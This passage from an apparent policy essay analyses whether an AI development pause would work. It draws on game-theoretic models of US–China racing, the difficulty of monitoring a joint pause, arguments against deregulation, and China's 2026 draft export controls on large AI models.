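In Gan's model, a pause greatly lowers the chance of a global catastrophe if the first country to finish the race ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Under that assumption, the chance is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A two-year joint pause lowers it to 7%. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance is 79% even with a two-year joint pause. Many of the inputs come from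 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

In the model, a national monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own programme safer but raises global risk when the follower keeps racing. Global risk rises because the limit slows the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

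A joint pause removes much of the reason to worry about leakage, but it becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that secretly restarted later in the pause would catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to discourage cheating costs more than the countries would pay after about 19 months. Even with that monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have about a 68% chance of getting away with it.

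### Would a country pause alone?

A country might pause alone if it feared losing control of AI more than losing to a rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to find when this would be in a country's interest. In their model, two countries each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning, the expected harm from racing is 1.5 times that value. Even a country certain to win would then do better not to race.

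A country that pauses is still harmed if its rival causes a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues therefore also identify a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the country behind it races to overtake. Of their situations, this one is most like a national suspension with foreign competitors. A smaller advantage from winning the race makes a pause more attractive, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

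The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Its argument doesn't apply well to ordinary hacking, which does serious damage but doesn't threaten both countries' survival. A government would be much less willing to accept a foreign lead to prevent it.

Abiri rejects the opposite idea, that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three assumptions, which are that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer. In his view, deregulation makes cyberattacks easier in the near term, helps more people build biological weapons later, and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. He thinks the idea persists partly because it suits technology companies that want less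 oversight.

Abiri argues that capabilities spread within months, which would make a national lead less valuable. This is a good reason to distrust companies that cite China whenever someone proposes a rule. If he is right, attackers will also soon find foreign replacements for a suspended model, so a national suspension will be less effective against misuse.

### China may close its models too

Leakage requires a foreign provider willing to serve new customers. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes GLM, about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models. The talks included models that the companies hadn't yet released, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that China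 would have to accept that some models would eventually become dangerous.

The outcome so far is a draft. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
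- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model on the market in October had passed the first test, but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models had fewer than 2 trillion parameters, although their next releases could have more. The third test is vague enough to cover many other models. The sources differ on the rule's scope. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", which would make the rule narrower.

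The draft would also ban exports of some AI tools for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Most users who wanted to switch to Chinese models during an American suspension could still do so under China's draft export controls. The draft doesn't restrict foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). It also exempts open-weight models that are already public, and the ministry has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. A company in Ohio could use DeepSeek's China-based service or keep running its copy of Kimi K3.

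The controls could change where leakage goes. Running a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export, so American cloud companies might lose access to the best new Chinese models while Chinese websites stayed open. Customers would then send more of their data to China, and American officials could no longer stop the use by ordering a domestic host to switch off the model. But the Chinese provider could monitor or withdraw a model it ran itself, which nobody can do with downloaded weights, so the risk of some kinds of misuse might fall.

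The public could comment on the changes until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. But a temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow now but is making clear that it can.

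Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. If these changes work, new Chinese models will be less useful to attackers who lose access to American ones. Users may be able to restore some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning models with downloadable weights, but they can fine-tune a closed Qwen model only if Alibaba lets them.

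The draft may also have the opposite effect in the short term, because it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Any weights they publish in the meantime would remain available to attackers during a later American suspension, even if Beijing then refused every new licence.
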